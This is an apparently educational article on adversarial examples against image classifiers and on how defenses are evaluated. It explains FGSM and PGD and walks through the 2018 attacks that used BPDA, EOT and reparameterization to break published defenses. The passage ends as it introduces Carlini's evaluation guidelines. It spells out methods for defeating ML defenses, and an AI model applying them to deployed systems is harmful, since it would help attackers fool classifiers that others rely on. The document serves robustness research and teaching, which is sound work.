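# Teaching adaptive evaluation of defenses against adversarial examples

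## Adversarial examples and how a defense is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known one, a photograph of a panda with an added pattern too faint for a person to see. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled it a gibbon. The pattern changed no pixel by more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Most of the research concerns images, but systems that classify sound, text and malware have the same weakness.

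A defense is a change to a model, its training or its inputs that is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) judged in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most had been tested incorrectly or incompletely, and that other researchers soon exposed the errors. The field settled on adaptive evaluation as the remedy, in which testers study how a defense works and then build attacks specifically against it.

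### Threat models

A claim that a model resists attack means little unless it specifies the attack. A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes to the input. The attacker may want any wrong answer or, in a "targeted" attack, a particular one. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and has no use for a harmless program being classified as malware.

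For images, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change to the input that the threat model allows. The common measures of change are L∞, the largest change to any single pixel; L2, the straight-line distance between the original and changed images; and L0, the number of pixels that differ. An L∞ budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 levels. Researchers reason that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so it should not alter the label. Carlini and colleagues concede that these limits describe real attackers poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

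In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defense. A black-box attacker can at most query the model and cannot see inside it. Black-box attacks can still succeed because an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. The attacker can therefore train a substitute model, create adversarial examples against it, and use them on the target.

A precise threat model also makes a defense's claims possible to refute. If the designers claim that their defense withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example at distance 1.4 disproves the claim. An example at distance 3 may be interesting, but it doesn't contradict the claim.

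### The attacker's problem

A classifier's loss is a number that measures how badly its output fits the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in this form:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

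Here θ stands for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input makes the problem approachable. It has one number per pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains networks, also computes this gradient efficiently.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the panda paper, uses the gradient once:

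1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss against the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss for every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign: plus where brightening the pixel raises the loss, minus where darkening it does.
4. Move every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign, and clip any value that has left the valid range. (The clipping appears in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019); the original formula omits it.)

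In symbols, the adversarial image is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

FGSM is crude, but it works because many small changes add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average absolute value m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, an ε of 0.1 and an m of 0.05, each pixel contributes only 0.005 on average, but the sum changes by 3.92. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

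For a linear model of that kind FGSM is exactly the worst case. A deep network's loss curves, so the gradient at the original image is a reliable guide only close to it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each pixel a small distance α in the direction of its sign.
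3. If any pixel now lies more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat with a fresh gradient each time. Evaluators often rerun the whole procedure from several random starts and count the image as lost if any run succeeds.

Each step computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection back into the budget.

Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to attack networks and to defend them through adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. One of their networks correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. With a budget of 8, the same network's accuracy fell as the attack improved, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When they ran the seven-step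 attack on a separately trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, as a black-box attacker might, accuracy was 64.2%.

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture covers only attacks that follow gradients, on networks whose gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples, and both conditions became important in later work.

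### Why failed attacks prove little

Ordinary accuracy is an average, and a few thousand test images are enough to estimate it well. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack. It is much harder to estimate because it depends on whether *any* permitted change to an input fools the model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. With a budget of 8, an attack can raise or lower each number by at most 8, so each can take up to 17 values. The number of possible perturbations of one image can therefore have more than 3,700 digits.

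Nobody can check every allowed perturbation, so the evaluator runs an attack and counts the images that are still classified correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, the image may be safe or the attack may have been too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the 45.8% above means "at most 45.8%". The true value can be much lower. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a different kind of attack produced an upper bound over 22% lower than a heavy run of PGD had given for the same classifier of handwritten digits.

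Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an evaluator can try to prove a lower bound on robustness or use attacks to demonstrate an upper bound. Proofs are sound but much harder to carry out, and all attempts up to then had needed approximations. Most evaluations therefore depend on attacks. A careless attack makes the designer's own defense look better, whereas in most of machine learning a careless experiment makes one's own method look worse.

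Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the designer has to show that no attack succeeds. Random testing falls far short of showing this. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

### Gradient masking and the adaptive attack

An attack can also fail because the defense has made the signal the attack follows unusable. For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number, rounds it to the nearest 0.1, and outputs "class 1" if the result is at least 0.5 and "class 0" otherwise. The input is 0.43, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.05.

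The input, 0.43, rounds to 0.4, so the output is class 0. Changing the input to 0.431 or 0.429 still gives 0.4, so the loss does not change and the gradient is exactly zero. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, and leaves the input unchanged. PGD from the same point takes a hundred steps of length zero. An evaluator who ran both would record that the input survived two white-box attacks, even though 0.46 is well within the budget, rounds to 0.5, and changes the output to class 1.

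This is gradient masking, which is any effect that leaves a model without gradients useful to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist. A random start would let PGD succeed here about three times in ten, because starts between 0.45 and 0.48 already give the wrong answer, but random starts are unreliable in an image with thousands of pixels. An attacker who knows about the rounding can instead treat the output as if it rose smoothly with the input, step upwards, and check each candidate against the real classifier. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a 2018 technique, generalizes this method.

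Masking can arise unintentionally. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites work in which networks trained on FGSM examples held up better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones. This is a warning sign, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Mądry and colleagues found a related failure at large budgets, where networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

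An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fixed, using knowledge of how the defense works. It is easy to confuse with a white-box attack. Running PGD on the rounding classifier was a white-box attack because the evaluator had every detail of the model, but it was not adaptive because the evaluator didn't use the detail that mattered.

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and holds that a cipher must stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to defenses. They let a defender keep a small secret, like a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from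 the observed one.

It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defense, even though a real attacker often does not know which one a company runs, because no designer can reasonably count on an algorithm staying secret. A defense that survives a fully informed attacker also survives an uninformed one, but surviving an uninformed attacker is almost no evidence that it would survive an informed one.

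### Defenses proposed and broken before 2018

Defensive distillation was the most prominent early case. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. Raising the temperature, a constant that divides the logits, makes those probabilities more even. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature and used its probabilities as training labels for a second network of the same design, also at a high temperature. They then ran the second network at a temperature of 1. The success rate of an existing attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the gains to smaller gradients, which distillation had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰. In *On the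 Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defense also stopped FGSM. Both tests used attacks that predated the defense.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) examined why the original attack had failed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Training at T = 100 had raised the average magnitude of the network's logits from 5.8 to 482. At the normal temperature, logits that large saturate the softmax, so the top class gets a probability of almost 1, small changes to the image barely affect it, and the gradient vanishes. The original attack used the logits directly, which avoids the vanishing gradient but gives a change in a very unlikely class the same weight as a change in a leading one. This flaw was minor on ordinary networks, but the larger logits made it severe enough for the attack to fail.

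Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and taking the gradient through it, along with two other minor changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against distilled networks, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended network, though they cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. In August, their longer paper introduced three new attacks, one for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ distances, and reported 100% success with all of them against distilled networks. The reduced gradients that had been offered as the explanation for the defense were a case of gradient masking.

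Because classifying adversarial examples correctly proved so hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten such detectors from seven papers, each under three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and its training method but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all of this and has access to the trained detector.

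One of the ten detectors was the classifier itself, retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the attacks made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained network, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. They found that five of the ten detectors added no robustness against a fully informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

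Some of the detectors worked for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples. One relied on a statistical signature that separated natural MNIST digits from attacked ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* shows that the signature arose because MNIST digits have blank borders, where attacks tend to put faint marks. The signature disappeared on CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame.

Another detector ran the network many times with random units switched off and flagged any input whose predictions were inconsistent. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed. They had combined the classifier and detector into a single function, as they had for other detectors, but its values varied too much in scale for gradient descent to handle. They then averaged the loss over many fixed random versions of the network, and this attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes nearly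 five times larger than usual, though still invisible, and they called this the only defense of the ten that they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have seemed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about it.

The paper ended by advising anyone proposing a defense to use strong iterative attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defense still fails, report false alarms, test on more than MNIST and release the code. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that much of this might seem obvious, but said that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it.

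## The 2018 attack on nine published defenses

By early 2018 most designers were testing their defenses with iterative attacks such as PGD. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted a number of defenses that year that appeared to withstand these attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine of these defenses again, adapting their methods to each. Seven relied on gradients that an attacker could not use. Six of these failed completely, and the seventh failed in part.

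Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR papers that claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. This rule excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They also included a detection method that its designers had not proposed as a defense. In their conference talk, they counted 13 defense papers at ICLR. The nine they examined and the three named exclusions make 12, and they did not account for the other paper. An earlier version of their paper covered only eight defenses, so the phrase "seven of eight" refers to the same work.

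They attacked each defense under the threat model its designers had chosen, to test the designers' own claims. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they used the whole test set and counted any wrong answer as a success. For ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs with many closely related categories, they used 1,000 random images and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman would have meant little. Most attacks ran for between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, though one against a defense called Defense-GAN took 50,000.

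A faulty copy of a defense may be easier to break than the original. Only four of the nine teams had released complete code, so Athalye and colleagues reproduced the designers' results using the designers' own, weaker attacks, shared their findings with the designers, and published all their code. One error still went unnoticed for two years.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

A network can mask its gradients by accident, when training happens to leave them pointing the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from how the designer built the defense, whether or not the designer intended it. They described three kinds and matched each with an attack:

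- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or are incorrect. A defense shatters them when it includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or when its arithmetic is numerically unstable. The matching attack is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices, either inside the network or in how it treats the input. The matching attack is expectation over transformation (EOT).
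- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next run. Backpropagation treats the whole chain as one extremely deep network and multiplies the derivatives of all its steps. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves about 10⁻⁴⁶ of the signal after 1,000 steps, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies the signal by about 10⁴¹. The matching attack is reparameterization.

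The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) includes the same three kinds in a formal definition.

In their talk, Athalye and colleagues considered the objection that obfuscated gradients were just gradient masking under a new name. They answered that, if so, seven of nine defenses at ICLR would not have relied on them. The answer is weak as a point about definitions, since they call obfuscated gradients a special case of gradient masking in their own paper. But it does show that knowing about gradient masking had not been enough for designers to recognise it in their own work.

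### BPDA, and thermometer encoding

Many defenses clean up the input before classifying it. If g is the cleaning step and f is an ordinary classifier, the defended classifier computes f(g(x)). When g is a step like rounding, its derivative is zero or undefined and no gradient reaches the input. However, g must leave the image roughly as it was, or the classifier would no longer recognise it. So g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

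∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In other words, the attacker runs the real defense forwards and leaves the cleaning step out when computing gradients.

The rounding classifier from the previous section, with its input of 0.43 and budget of 0.05, shows how this works. The correct answer is class 0, and the classifier outputs class 1 once the rounded value reaches 0.5. To give the attacker a loss to follow, suppose the classifier turns the rounded value z into a probability for class 1 of 1/(1 + e^(−20(z − 0.5))). This equals one half at z = 0.5, so the decisions stay the same. BPDA then proceeds as follows:

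1. Run the real classifier. The input 0.43 rounds to 0.4, and the probability of class 1 is 0.12.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the rounded value, which is about 2.4.
3. Pass this back through the rounding. The true derivative of rounding is 0, which would erase the signal. BPDA uses 1 instead, so the gradient at the input is 2.4, and its sign is positive.
4. Move the input up by 0.015, to 0.445. It still rounds to 0.4, so the gradient is the same.
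5. Move up again, to 0.46. This rounds to 0.5, and the real classifier outputs class 1.

The stand-in should be used only when computing gradients. An attacker who also removed the rounding from the forward run would be attacking a different classifier. The highest input within the budget is 0.48, and without rounding the classifier gives it only a 0.40 probability of being class 1, so this attacker would conclude that no adversarial example exists. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in the forward run too was many times less effective against one real defense and did not work at all against another.

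The general form of BPDA applies to any layer that lacks a useful derivative. The attacker picks a smooth function that resembles the layer and uses it in place of the layer in the backward pass. This makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

Thermometer encoding was one of the defenses that BPDA broke. Buckman and colleagues introduced it in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018) to counter networks' tendency to behave almost linearly, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value x with a row of l zeros and ones, where entry k is 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds 0.1 through 0.6 but not 0.7.

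A small change to a pixel often leaves this row unchanged. The budget was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (8 on the 0–255 scale), so a pixel at 0.66 can rise to 0.691 without reaching the next threshold, but a pixel at 0.68 can cross it. With ten levels, a little over half of all possible pixel values lie within 0.031 of a threshold, so the attacker can still change the rows of many pixels.

Ordinary gradient steps do not apply to zeros and ones, so Buckman and colleagues devised their own attack on the encoded values, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), and also used it to generate examples for adversarial training. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

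For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth stand-in for the encoding, and chose

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

where τ̂(x)ₖ is the stand-in for entry k. They then wrote that the true encoding is the floor of this function, meaning its value rounded down to a whole number. The formula is easy to test at x = 0.66 and k = 3. The stand-in gives 0.66 − 0.3 = 0.36, and its floor is 0. The definition requires 1, because 0.66 is greater than 0.3. The ceiling, which rounds up, gives the correct answer for every entry. The floor would turn every pixel into a row of zeros, because the stand-in never reaches 1.

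The mistake does not affect the attack as described. BPDA uses the true encoding in the forward pass and takes only the slope from the stand-in, which is 1 for entries whose threshold the pixel has passed and 0 for the others. But a student who copied the floor into the forward pass would feed the network blank images.

Without adversarial training, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0% at that budget and to 1% at 0.015, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection. With adversarial training, the network kept 80% under LS-PGA, as Buckman and colleagues had claimed, but only 30% under BPDA. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which used no encoding, kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explained that the encoded network had been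 trained only against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, and could not adapt to a stronger one.

### EOT, and two randomized defenses

Some defenses make fresh random choices each time they classify an image. The attacker knows how the defense makes these choices but cannot predict the next one. A gradient computed from a single run shows how to change the image to fool that run, but the same change may fail on the next.

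EOT, which Athalye had introduced with other colleagues in 2017, looks for a change that works on average. Let t be one random transformation of the input and T the distribution it comes from. The attack uses the identity

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))], with t drawn from T

The left side is the gradient of the average output. The right side is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate:

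1. Draw several random transformations from the same distribution as the defense.
2. Apply each to the current image and compute the gradient through both the transformation and the classifier.
3. Average the gradients and take one step.
4. Draw new transformations and repeat.

Averaging helps because a single gradient is often misleading. Suppose the gradient for some pixel always has the same size and has the right sign in 70% of runs. A single run then gives the wrong sign 30% of the time, while the average of eleven runs does so about 8% of the time.

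One of the randomized defenses, by Xie and colleagues, scaled a 299 × 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at random in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. If the image can land anywhere in the frame, there are 12,528 possible patterns. They had tried three attacks, the strongest of which optimised over a small fixed set of patterns. Under that attack, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible".

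EOT needs only a few random patterns at each step to estimate the average. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns. They used EOT to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, counting an attack as successful only if the defense misclassified the image ten times out of ten. They also objected to limiting the attacker's computing power. If an attack takes ten seconds against one defense and one second against another, and the two defenses fail equally often, the first is no more robust than the second.

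*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) describes a defense that puts the randomness inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly sets some units in each layer to zero and is more likely to keep units with large activations. It draws r times from the layer with replacement, and each draw selects a unit with activation hⱼ with probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|. The unit therefore survives with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. SAP divides each surviving activation by qⱼ to keep the layer's total output about the same.

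SAP's designers had tested it with single gradient steps, each based on one random run. Athalye and colleagues instead combined the gradients of 10 random runs at every step. They also had to fix exploding gradients caused by dividing by very small survival probabilities. They reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

These SAP results came from a faulty copy of the defense. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written by the defense's first author and one of its attackers, explains that SAP should average its output over many random runs. Carlini left this step out when he rebuilt the defense, and he took sole responsibility for the error. Accuracy on unmodified images then fell short of the published figure of about 83%, and he had to double the recommended value of r to recover it.

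For example, in a layer of four units with activations 6, 3, 1 and 0, the unit with activation 1 survives 34% of the time at the recommended setting, r = 4. With r = 8 it survives 57% of the time, and the unit with activation 3 goes from 76% to 94%. The copy dropped fewer units, so it was less random and weaker than the real defense.

When Dhillon and Carlini restored the averaging, using 100 runs, the 2018 attack stopped working, and SAP kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. Even after more than 10,000 gradient steps, the attack reached its target label on fewer than half of the images. To check for gradient masking, they then tried adversarial examples made on the same network without SAP, which reached their target label 70% of the time. Since gradients from the undefended network were more useful, they applied BPDA, keeping SAP in the forward pass and leaving it out when computing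 gradients, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

SAP was therefore still broken, but the published evidence for this had been wrong for two years. Dhillon and Carlini wrote that the need for a different setting should have exposed the mistake, and that nobody would have found it if the code for both papers had not been released. They also warned against treating BPDA as a cure-all, because its gradients are incorrect and careless use often weakens an attack.

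### Reparameterization, and a partial success

Some defenses clean the input with a long computation g, such as an optimization loop, and backpropagating through it gives vanishing or exploding gradients. Reparameterization avoids backpropagating through g. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then searches over z instead of over images. The gradient needs to go only through f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

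Defense-GAN, one of the nine defenses, uses a generator G, a network that Samangouei and colleagues trained to turn a list of random numbers z into an image resembling a handwritten digit. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, taking many gradient steps from several random starts, and then classifies G(z) instead of x. Because the generator learned only from real digits, its designers hoped it could not produce adversarial examples.

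Athalye and colleagues found that it can. They set h to the generator itself and minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where the first term keeps the image close to the original, ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and c balances the two. They ran 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, and succeeded on every image. The average change was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense. These figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel.

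This attack defeats an ideal Defense-GAN that always finds the closest image, but not the one that Samangouei and colleagues built. Their search is inexact, so when it receives an adversarial image that the generator made, it returns a slightly different image that is no longer adversarial. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%. They note in their results table that the principle behind the defense has 0% accuracy and that imperfections account for the rest. That is fair as a description of the principle, but 55% is still the lowest accuracy they demonstrated for the working system.

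PixelDefend uses a similar idea on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues used a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. They claimed 46% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and dismissed attacks on the complete system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to get around these problems and reduced accuracy to 9%. Across the nine defenses, reparameterization succeeded only against the idealised version of Defense-GAN. The attacks on the real Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, the two defenses with vanishing gradients, used BPDA.

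### The defenders' side

Guo and colleagues proposed five ways to transform an ImageNet photograph before classifying it. The three simple ones were cropping and rescaling it, reducing its colour depth, and compressing it as a JPEG. A fourth dropped random pixels and filled them in again. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilt the picture from small patches of clean images. Under the strongest attack they tested, the best of these kept over 60% accuracy. They considered it "particularly crucial" to a strong defense that the attacker has no access to the random choices.

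Athalye and colleagues used EOT on cropping, BPDA on colour depth and JPEG compression, and both together on the other two. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defense at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the distribution of the defense's random choices but not the choices themselves, and EOT needs only the distribution. Guo and colleagues told them privately that the defense might be stronger against an attacker who did not fully know the quilting process. Athalye and colleagues included this in a footnote but did not test it. The claim is reasonable, but it concerns a different threat model with a weaker attacker, and it would also need an argument that the details of the quilting can stay secret.

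Ma and colleagues trained a detector using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a number computed from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours. They had found that LID was larger for adversarial examples from existing attacks than for normal images. They objected to Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant the method as a defense. However, they had also argued that the detector was hard to evade, and had supported this with an adaptive attack of their own that never succeeded.

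Athalye and colleagues identified why that attack had failed. It pushed an image towards or away from its current nearest neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image moves, so the gradient gives poor guidance. They found that no adaptation was necessary and ran an existing attack on the undefended network until it misclassified the images with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images. Accuracy on the attacked images was 2% at a budget of 0.015. The results table gives 5% at 0.031, which is odd because a larger budget should not leave higher accuracy. The higher figure may count the images that the detector caught.

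Another objection was that Athalye and colleagues had broken the parts of some defenses separately but never attacked them together. They conceded this in their talk, but replied that a combination of weak defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest part, unless there is reason to think the parts cover each other's weaknesses. They cited earlier work for this general expectation, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular combination.

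### The results, and the two defenses that held

| Defense | Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Gradient problem | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding* | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% | Shattered | BPDA |
| Input transformations* | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% | Shattered, some also stochastic | BPDA and EOT |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 5% | Shattered | High-confidence examples |
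| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% (0.1% after correction) | Stochastic | EOT (BPDA after correction) |
| Random resizing and padding* | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% | Stochastic | EOT |
| PixelDefend* | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 9% | Vanishing | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% | Vanishing | BPDA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 47% | None found | Iterative gradient attacks |
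| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 15% | None found | Iterative gradient attacks |

Apart from the corrected SAP figure, the accuracies come from Athalye and colleagues' published table. They are hard to compare across datasets because ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and MNIST is much easier. For the input transformations, the table lists a perturbation budget of 0.005, but the paper's text gives 0.05.

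An asterisk marks the four defenses whose designers also proposed combining them with adversarial training. A limitation is that the figures for these four are for the defense alone. Athalye and colleagues did report that combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training was worse than adversarial training alone, and that combining PixelDefend with it was no better. They acknowledged in their talk that they had not usually tried the combination.

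The two defenses without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues and found adversarial examples for about half of the images, which matched what Mądry and colleagues had reported. Mądry and colleagues had also already tested for every symptom of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed. Athalye and colleagues noted that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset the size of ImageNet, and that training on L∞ examples gives only limited protection against other kinds of change to an image.

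Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, also held up, though it gave much weaker protection than the method of Mądry and colleagues. It trains a second network on adversarial examples made against a first one, together with single-step examples, which take less computation to make. Na and colleagues had tested it with a strong attack and reported about 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, so there was little left to refute. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70% at the same budget. A defense can therefore pass a re-evaluation because its designers measured it properly, even if it doesn't protect much.

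### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms that suggest a defense is masking gradients:

1. **Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** An iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so if it does worse it has probably become stuck.
2. **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** The white-box attacker knows more and should never do worse.
3. **Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success.** An attacker who may change the image without limit can turn it into anything, so any failure is a fault in the attack.
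4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
5. **A larger budget does not increase success.** More room should always help the attacker, and much more room should help noticeably.

The rounding classifier shows four of the five signs. PGD starting at 0.43 gets a gradient of zero and doesn't move, however large the budget (signs 3 and 5). About three in ten random points within the budget fool the classifier (sign 4). A black-box attacker could train a substitute without rounding, use FGSM to move the input from 0.43 to 0.48, and fool the real classifier, which rounds 0.48 to 0.5 (sign 2). Comparing single-step with iterative attacks does not expose the problem, since both fail.

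Buckman and colleagues had evidence of sign 2 in their own paper. Their white-box attack left the thermometer-encoded network with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made without access to it, on an ordinary adversarially trained network, lowered its accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack had complete access to the network, so it must have been missing adversarial examples that existed, and the network's true robustness was at most 67%.

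Other designers had similar evidence. Ma and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on their LID detector with no limit on the size of the change, yet it never succeeded. Samangouei and colleagues also attacked Defense-GAN without a limit, and the attack fooled their most vulnerable model 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%. Both results are cases of sign 3. Sign 2 led Dhillon and Carlini to the repaired attack on SAP.

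These signs can show that an evaluation is flawed, but an evaluation without them may be flawed too. In the early version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues wrote that every gradient-masking defense they knew of had at least one of these signs. The published version contains only the more cautious statement that the list may not cover every case.

The designers had made a serious effort to evaluate their defenses. The attackers estimated that evaluation took up about half of most of the papers. At least four of the seven teams had built an attack for their own defense: LS-PGA for thermometer encoding, the fixed set of patterns for random resizing, the attack on the LID score, and an attack that backpropagated through Defense-GAN's search. Each of these attacks was too weak, and each team took the attack's failure as evidence for the defense. One attempt at an adaptive attack is therefore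 not necessarily a strong test.

In their talk, Athalye and colleagues said the aim of an evaluation is to try to show that the defense is wrong, and fail. They compared a final adaptive attack to testing a model on data it did not see in training. If the designer changes the defense afterwards, the earlier result no longer counts, and the attack must account for the new version. They also recommended reporting the strongest attack for each image instead of the average result of each attack. They advised anyone who wanted to build a defense to learn to break existing ones first, and suggested starting with Defense-GAN on MNIST, which they had only partly broken, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which they had not broken.

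## The guideline document "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness"

The paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner won a best-paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the award came with a second talk. Carlini (2018) used that talk to give advice on evaluating defenses, which he then wrote up on his website in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. He dated the page 26 May 2018, but he must have finished it later, because it describes the July conference in the past tense.

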